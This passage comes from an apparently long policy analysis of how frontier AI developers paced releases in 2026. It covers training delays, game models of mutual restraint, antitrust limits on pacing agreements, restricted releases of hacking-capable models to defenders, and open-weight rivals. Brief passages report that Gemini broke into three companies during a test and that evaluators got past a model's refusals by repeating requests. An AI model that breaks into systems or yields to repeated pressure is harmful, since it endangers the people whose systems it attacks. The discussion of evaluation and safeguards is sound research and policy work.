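The hold can be consistent with the releases of 9 November. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic had "recently" paused general release and pushed back "some model launches". The hold may have begun after 9 November, or it may cover only models more capable than those launched that day. The second explanation fits Amodei's stated reason, and Scripps News describes the November models as updates to existing lines. Either way, customers kept getting new Claude models until shortly before the stock market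 listing. The passage does not identify the models Anthropic held back or give their original launch dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long the hold delayed them.

Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Its separate 14-day rule applies after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but they may use it for safety, security and alignment work. The company calls the rule an experiment. The wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

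The best sign that Anthropic slowed down is that it reassigned staff. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and it was moving more than 100 others. While they do that work, these people cannot make the next model more capable. But smaller research projects continued, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei admitted that these would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

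Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic could still plausibly have delayed for ordinary security reasons. It was setting up isolated computing clusters to protect its weights, and a company might sensibly wait to train a valuable model until it can store the model safely. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors in its October share prospectus, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as an example for others.

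Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came near a product launch or a financing event, but admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launched products so often that year, while preparing to sell shares, that almost any date would have fallen near one or the other.

### Google's Gemini 4 models

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first, and released Gemini 4 Neon seven weeks later, on 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article sceptical of Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November.

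Google had much the same reasons for caution as its rivals. On 18 September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that month that the company saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. Recursive self-improvement was one of the two developments that had persuaded Amodei to call for pacing.

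Google is not known to have paused training or shelved a model in response, though it may have done so privately. Its four launches may also overstate how fast its capabilities grew, if several of the models were versions of one system trained months before. But when Amodei announced his delays at the end of November, Google's recent releases were the clearest sign that a rival would not delay its own models.

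### Which steps rivals matched

Rivals matched the promise to admit outside evaluators sooner than the other promises, and it did not delay any product. OpenAI made the same promise almost immediately, and six companies accepted some form of outside evaluation in the White House accord.

The companies were much slower to match delays. After OpenAI stopped training its best models in late September, Google launched the Gemini 4 series and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra when Anthropic's training delay was already public, and advertised it as better than Fable 5.2 at multistep professional work for 5% of the cost. In the two-developer example, each company earns 10 if both wait, but a company that waits while the other releases earns 2. OpenAI and Anthropic were each in roughly the second situation at different times, and neither got the 10.

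Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It announced no new delay but proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

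OpenAI took a step that rivals could match by publishing its own perplexity scores over time, although they were commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI wants to use it as one measure of capability. If Anthropic and Google published their scores too, each company would know a little more about how fast the others were moving. OpenAI wrote that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

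In these months neither OpenAI nor Anthropic visibly made its restraint depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI resumed training after changing its controls and did not cite a rival's launch as a reason. Anthropic kept its training delay in place even though Google and OpenAI had both released new models. Both companies seem to have acted on their own view of the risks. Six months is a short test, since a company that wanted to respond to a training delay announced in November might have to wait until 2027 for a run of its own to postpone.

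The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps interpret this failure. It models a two-player race with four possible outcomes. Both players pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". In "Trust", both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. Better information could help in Trust, but Subversion ends only when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. The newspaper applies the model to the United States and China. If the model is applied to companies, OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of themselves seem to fit Trust. Google's releases are consistent with either Trust or Subversion, and nobody outside the company can tell which fits better.

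### What the restrained companies lost

OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Both companies gain by making their sacrifices look large. Lost customers would also be hard to count, because both companies were selling other models during their pauses and buyers were responding to price too. Investors had not abandoned OpenAI, which was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its listing until the following year.

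Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delays. They closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The price had already been swinging widely. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that the company sold the shares at $83, and that they rose by more than a third on their first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November. By the last close before the essay, they had recovered to $91.88, 24% above that low.

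Index funds also had to buy the shares on 30 November, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close. The rise is poor evidence that shareholders rewarded a six-week delay, and shows at most that they did not consider it a disaster.

### What outsiders could check

Unlike a launch, a company's decision not to start a training run is visible to few people. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The post still accepts that the company moved something, because investor-protection law makes a false statement in a share prospectus legally risky. That makes the prospectus the most credible evidence for this voluntary delay.

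The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests. The later SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as a model, limited missiles that satellites could count. Satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself, and a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

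The 14-day rule is even harder to check. An outsider would have to know when Anthropic finished a model, which research used it during the next two weeks, and whether that research was about safety or capability. Some projects could be about both, and the company decides how to classify them.

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted text.

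Few evaluators have this much freedom. Anthropic has three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Johnson says that SecureBio, METR and the consulting firm Accenture all have "employee-like access". NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

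A METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November and separate from the embedded work, illustrates the difficulty of reassuring rivals without helping them catch up. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This means that Anthropic was speeding up during the months when Amodei called for a slower pace, which outsiders could not have learned without METR's access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others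 how to go faster.

Even so, evaluators could make reciprocal promises easier to keep. In the repeated game, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.87 if breaches emerge only in six-monthly reports. If METR reported a breach within one seven-week round, a δ of 0.6 would be enough. This would require developers to allow timely publication, as METR has asked them to do. OpenAI and Google would also have to give evaluators access similar to what Anthropic gives. Otherwise, the two companies could learn whether Anthropic was keeping its promises, while Anthropic would learn much less about them.

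### Why an agreement to wait may be unlawful

Even companies that trusted one another might not be free to agree on a delay. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between rivals to restrict output or slow innovation. The example with two developers shows why, since both earn more when both wait, and customers get the product later. Companies in a cartel also raise their profits by jointly holding back what they sell, so an official could not tell from the profits that a pacing agreement had a different purpose.

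Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. Federal agencies also withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced it by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, met lawmakers in Washington in September to support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk. He said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But on 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies, which he did not name, had asked Congress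 and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Altman also argued that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law to earn public confidence. He described steps a company can take alone, such as independent auditors and safety cases. Amodei wanted the exemption for joint limits on speed, so he and Altman disagree less than they seem to.

Antitrust officials make a similar distinction. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption, but that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using 2014 government guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. That guidance covers technical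 warnings and defences, but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate when they release models. A bill in Congress would protect the exchange of information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the bill as a narrow exception.

Mondaq's article advises companies to keep making their own decisions. A developer can announce its own delay and hope that others follow. If it privately offers to wait if its rivals do too, and they accept, the result looks much more like an agreement in restraint of trade. The antitrust risk is therefore probably lowest for an unconditional promise, which does least to deter rivals, and highest for the exchange of promises that reciprocal enforcement needs.

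### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He accused AI companies of "moat digging", or asking for barriers that would keep challengers out. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar worries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's essay on similar grounds, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that frontier developers can afford many lawyers, so rules aimed only at them let them write the rules and shut out everyone else.

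Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. He also accepts that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But this exemption does not fully answer the objection because, as Tech Trenches points out, a developer trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion.

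The charge is more convincing against a legal exemption, or against rules that the leaders help write, than against a delay a company imposes on itself. A developer that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not stop other companies from releasing models, and Google released several.

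## Limited releases of models with strong hacking abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept launching products through the autumn of 2026, but all three withheld their models' strongest hacking abilities from the general public. Each offered organisations that defend computer systems access to models that find and exploit software flaws, and gave everyone else a more restricted version or none. This is the strongest apparent case of rival developers following a common norm about release.

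### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of the same choice when they find a flaw in a program. Publishing the flaw at once warns users but also helps attackers. If the researchers tell nobody, the company that makes the program may never fix it. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they tell the company privately and publish later.

Landolt and colleagues take the standard theory of disclosing software flaws from a 2008 paper by Arora, Telang and Xu. A coordinator sets a date for publishing the flaw, and the software company decides when to release a repair, or patch. The best deadline gives the company time to write the patch but is short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

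The practice protects users only if attackers do not already know the flaw, if the company can fix it before someone else finds it, and if users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Many people can now use AI agents to find the same flaw cheaply, and attackers can turn a patch into a working attack in hours rather than days or weeks.

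The comparison with security disclosure fits hacking models much better than it fit GPT-2, because software companies can fix the flaws a model finds. But a security researcher usually keeps a few flaws secret until a fixed date, while an AI developer withholds a general ability to find thousands, which rivals may soon have too.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison reported that day that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The company expected similar hacking abilities to spread soon, possibly to people less committed to using them safely.

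Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but offered participants up to $100 million in credits.

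The partners used the time to find flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the programme. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the figure of 10,000 includes flaws whether or not they had been repaired, and an attacker with a similar model could still find any that hadn't been.

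In June Anthropic released models of this class to the public under the name Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas. It kept the less restricted versions, called Mythos, for vetted organisations. It kept this division on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes the two as variants of one model.

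Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, so the public waited about four months. The head start it announced for defenders was shorter, running from 7 April to some point in June. That is 8 to 12 weeks, less than the 90 days software companies usually get to fix reported flaws.

### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei's statement about the cost comes from a 21 October post on X, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the post, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *I take responsibility* that Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked AI safety bill.

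One was the delay of Mythos, which he thought had erased much of Anthropic's lead. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He said the delay let many companies secure their systems before models with such abilities became widely available, but admitted that parts of the programme could have gone better.

The claim about the lead is plausible. Four months is more than twice the seven weeks for which a typical leading model has held the top score on Epoch AI's index. But Amodei gave no figure for lost sales, and Anthropic grew very fast while it held the model back. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, Muppidi and Hirsch report revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier. Observer reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which implies $16.9 billion for July to September.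 Some of that increase may be sales that the delay had postponed, but at this growth rate Anthropic would probably have sold more in the later quarter anyway.

thezvi agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several of them. He does not say whether Mythos was one.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) divides Daybreak, the company's programme for defenders, into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Red partners get models trained to look for flaws and test whether they can be exploited. The newest of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer risky requests for work that could serve either attack or defence.

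OpenAI had said a few days earlier that it was delaying its next model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it found in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders got a more permissive version of an existing model while OpenAI held back the stronger one.

OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, only about four weeks after it announced the delay, and said it would open the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

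Such refusals also affect legitimate work. Axios reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. To reach some defenders with little money, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. This may cost OpenAI well below $1 billion if the company values the access at its normal prices.

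### Fairwind and Gemini 4 Argon

Google began with a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it had tuned to find, confirm and patch flaws. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced it on 21 July and limited it to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* points out that Google published no price, no criteria for choosing partners and no date for general release.

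On 2 September Google expanded this pilot into a programme called Fairwind. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) describes it as limited access for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as priority defenders. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026), an automated summary, reports more than 650 partners.

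Fairwind partners received a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. It scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, which was higher than Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Google could have used that result to sell the model to any company, but it kept the restriction. It launched the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same time, so Fairwind did not delay the general model.

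Gemini 4 Argon may be a different case, because Google restricted access to a whole frontier model when it announced it on 30 September. That restriction alone does not show that Google put defenders first, since companies also limit early access to test an unfinished product or ration computing power.

| Model | Wait before general release | Withheld from the general public afterwards | Cost the developer has named |
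|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About four months | Advanced abilities in hacking and biology | Much of a lead of several months |
| GPT-6 Astra | About four weeks from the announced delay to the first customers | Advanced hacking abilities | No known figure for the delay |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None known | The separate Cyber model | None known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

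Only Anthropic clearly held back a finished frontier model for months. The three companies were much more alike in what they withheld than in how long they waited.

### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, describes a race between defenders and attackers that can be used to calculate the best delay. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and issue a patch, while attackers must find the flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

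Each player attempts one step a week. An attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model, except that issuing a finished patch always succeeds. If the probability is *p*, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a player has a 0.22 chance of finding a flaw in any week, so this step takes about 4.5 weeks. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

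| Who has Mythos Preview (others have Opus 4.6) | Attacker has an exploit | Defender issues a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Attacker and defender | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both players get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. When only the defender gets it, the defender finishes 1.5 weeks ahead. The gap between the two players' abilities therefore matters more than their shared level of ability. Whichever model each player has, users take another nine weeks to install the patch everywhere, so an attacker who finishes early can do damage for longer.

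The full game also lets attackers work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs. Losses are measured in units of the damage an exploit does in one week when no user has a patch. If everyone moves from the older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fall slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22. If the attacker stays one generation behind, losses fall to 9.47 and attack frequency to 0.26.

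The developer must weigh this benefit against its loss from delay, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05 units a week. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, it reduces the defender's losses by 3.48 units, while the developer loses 1.2. With one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks.

These lengths depend heavily on the assumed cost. If each week of delay cost more than about 0.145 units, a 24-week head start would leave the developer worse off than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. Landolt and colleagues could not find the real cost in public data, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which neither immediate release nor a complete embargo was the best choice.

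The finding that some head start is best is more robust. When the game was recalculated with 150 random sets of abilities for each of four successive model upgrades, a head start came out best in 80% to 95% of them. But the abilities themselves are estimates by five simulated experts, all running on the language model GPT-5.1. The experts may share that model's errors, in which case the spread between their answers understates the uncertainty.

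The game also assumes that the defender always sees how far the attacker has got (full observability), which no real company can do. Landolt and colleagues reply that this assumption helps the defender under every release policy, so it does not create the advantage of early access. The game contains at most three flaws, while Glasswing's partners found thousands. It treats all defenders as one player with the new model, but most real defenders had to wait for it.

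The game has only one developer, which is its most important omission for a question about competition. If a rival releases a similar model, attackers get the ability anyway, so the head start ends and further waiting is pointless. According to Constantin, Anthropic itself said by October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

Glasswing's announced head start of 8 to 12 weeks was a third to half of the 24 weeks in the main result, and closer to the 12 weeks for a single flaw. The safeguards on Fable presumably kept part of the gap after June, since ordinary users still could not easily use the model's full hacking abilities.

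### Other reasons for the restrictions

Scarce computing power could explain part of Anthropic's delay. The company's share prospectus lists a shortage of it among the main risks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the new model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price, which may mean that the earlier model was much harder to supply. But a shortage cannot explain the restrictions that remained. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so withholding Mythos from the public saves little or no computing power. A shortage probably doesn't explain Google's restrictions either, since its restricted models are versions of its small, cheap Flash line.

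The US government clearly affected some of the later restrictions. Anthropic consulted it before expanding Glasswing in June. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time after its launch, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations once the government had lifted export controls and approved the access. Law is much less likely to have caused the decision in April. In June, Amodei was still asking in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to be given the power to block a dangerous model, and he later recalled that this request was at or beyond the edge of accepted opinion. Officials may still have applied pressure in private.

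The effect of legal liability is harder to separate from that of a norm. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of product liability and damage to its reputation. A company about to sell shares has good reason to fear that criminals will use its model to rob a bank, because courts and customers might then punish it. OpenAI and Google face similar risks, so all three companies could have adopted the same policy without caring what the others expected.

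The defenders are also valuable business partners. Amazon and Google had financed Anthropic, and Observer names Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the partners in a private sale of Anthropic's shares in November. Those five companies make up almost half of Glasswing's outside launch partners. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme for building OpenAI's models into security companies' products, which gives OpenAI another way to sell them. These business interests help explain who received access, though some of the same companies also maintain the operating systems and cloud services that most need repair. The interests explain less well why a developer would refuse other paying customers.

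Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. In an interview quoted in The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, Amodei recalled that some early users had called Mythos a "super weapon". But a developer can get publicity without a long delay, and the partners used the months after the announcement for their work. Tech Trenches, which usually suspects Anthropic of seeking attention, complains that the company drew far less attention to this four-month delay than to its six-week delay in training.

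### Signs of a shared norm

Some of the early users also told Anthropic, "Please don't release this." Their request would be good evidence for a norm if Anthropic changed its plans as a result. But the account comes from Amodei, and it does not show that Anthropic had planned to release the model sooner.

The similarity between the programmes is better evidence. Within five months of Glasswing's launch, OpenAI and Google were also giving selected defenders special access to models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic and Google both wrote of giving defenders a "head start", and OpenAI warned that defenders had little time left to prepare. Software companies already accepted that the people who can repair a flaw should hear about it before attackers do, and the three developers could draw on that expectation. Google gave defenders early access even when its model outscored its rivals'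 on a public test.

However, there is little sign that the three companies enforce restraint on each other. None is known to have threatened to open its hacking models to everyone if another did so first, and none has yet tested what the punishment would be. The companies also did not set a publication date in advance, which is how coordinated disclosure puts pressure on the slower side. Anthropic said only that it hoped to open Mythos 5 more broadly "in the future".

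The restriction may have held mainly because developers lost little by it, since they can withhold hacking abilities and still sell the rest of the model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. In the example with two developers, this is like earning much more than 2 for waiting alone and much less than 16 for releasing early alone, so neither developer has much reason to release early.

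Restrictions can drive away more customers in biology. In the same October post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block a lot of legitimate research, and that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive.

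## Developers who do not share the norm

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can keep strong hacking abilities from the public only while no other developer gives similar abilities away. Several capable developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their best models.

### When one release is enough

Whether a single outsider can undo everyone else's restraint depends partly on the kind of harm. Suppose ten developers have equal numbers of users, and nine of them delay a launch until their models stop giving dangerous medical advice. The tenth launches at once. If no users switch developers, the nine still prevent about nine-tenths of the harm. But a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital computers needs only one model. It will use the tenth developer's, so the other nine developers' caution does little to prevent the attack.

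The outsider must also be close behind to undo most of the benefit of the others' restraint. If its models are a year behind the best, that restraint keeps the newest abilities from the gang for up to a year, which is long enough to repair many flaws. If they are a week behind, the delay is only a week. Restraint can also slow the outsider down, because weaker developers often train their models on the answers of stronger models (distillation), which they can't do without access to those models.

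### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list, partly because it feared deceptive and abusive pictures. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival generator that ran on a good home computer and had a safety filter that users could remove. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September. It said that experience with early users had improved its safeguards, so competition may not have caused the change. But by then the list offered much less protection, since people could make similar pictures without OpenAI. OpenAI had kept to its release schedule after students replicated GPT-2, but those students were not competing for its customers.

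In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recover them. Two US senators criticised the company that June for its handling of the release. Despite this criticism, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, more openly in July, allowing almost anyone to download it.

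### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch AI identified the most recent leading model that the best open model had plausibly caught up with. This test favors open models, because one counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates from resampled data. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

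The true gap between open and closed models may be even wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, which hides part of the gap.

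*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that open models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the simulations because it ran few of them, and the networks had no active defenders. It also warns that open models may not repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release but well below the strongest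 closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months in October, when the best open model was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. That estimate is less alarming than Anthropic's reported view that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Either way, open models can already do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

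Project Glasswing's announced head start of 8 to 12 weeks fits within a lag of four months. Landolt and colleagues calculated 24 weeks for two flaws, which would fit within a lag of six or seven months but not four.

### What open-weight developers have held back

Z.ai (Zhipu AI) is the clearest case of an open-weight developer delaying a release for safety reasons. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company then published the weights and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction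 with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require for their strongest hacking models.

Z.ai's two-week delay was hardly longer than an ordinary gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, waited 11 days with its Kimi K3 in July, for no known safety reason. Z.ai's stated reason and the partners' early access are therefore better evidence of restraint than the delay. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation. It also says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks.

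Moonshot limited its model's hacking ability instead of delaying its release. It removed material on hacking from the data and exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October and planned to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified these scores, and the restricted model still outperformed its predecessor. But restoring missing knowledge is probably harder than overcoming a model's refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI repeated the request until it complied.

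DeepSeek, the best known of these Chinese companies, set conditions for publishing weights in December. The framework, reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), has three levels, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. DeepSeek assigns a level separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems.

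| Level | The model's abilities | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models in one dangerous area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

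If DeepSeek cannot show that margin, it may postpone the release, substitute another model or limit some abilities. It may still sell access through its own servers. DeepSeek has not closed any model under the framework so far, and it judges its own compliance.

These levels depend on what other developers have done. An L2 model drops to L1 if someone else publishes a stronger open model, so each open release makes the next one easier. The threshold for L3 rises whenever the closed developers improve, and Moonshot's aim is also defined relative to a moving frontier. A slowdown by the American companies could therefore restrain some Chinese open releases too, if DeepSeek and Moonshot keep to what they wrote.

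Mistral, the French developer, relies on its customers to add safety controls. A developer can also test how attackers might misuse an open-weight model before releasing it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them further for harmful purposes and evaluated the result.

### Openness as a competitive choice

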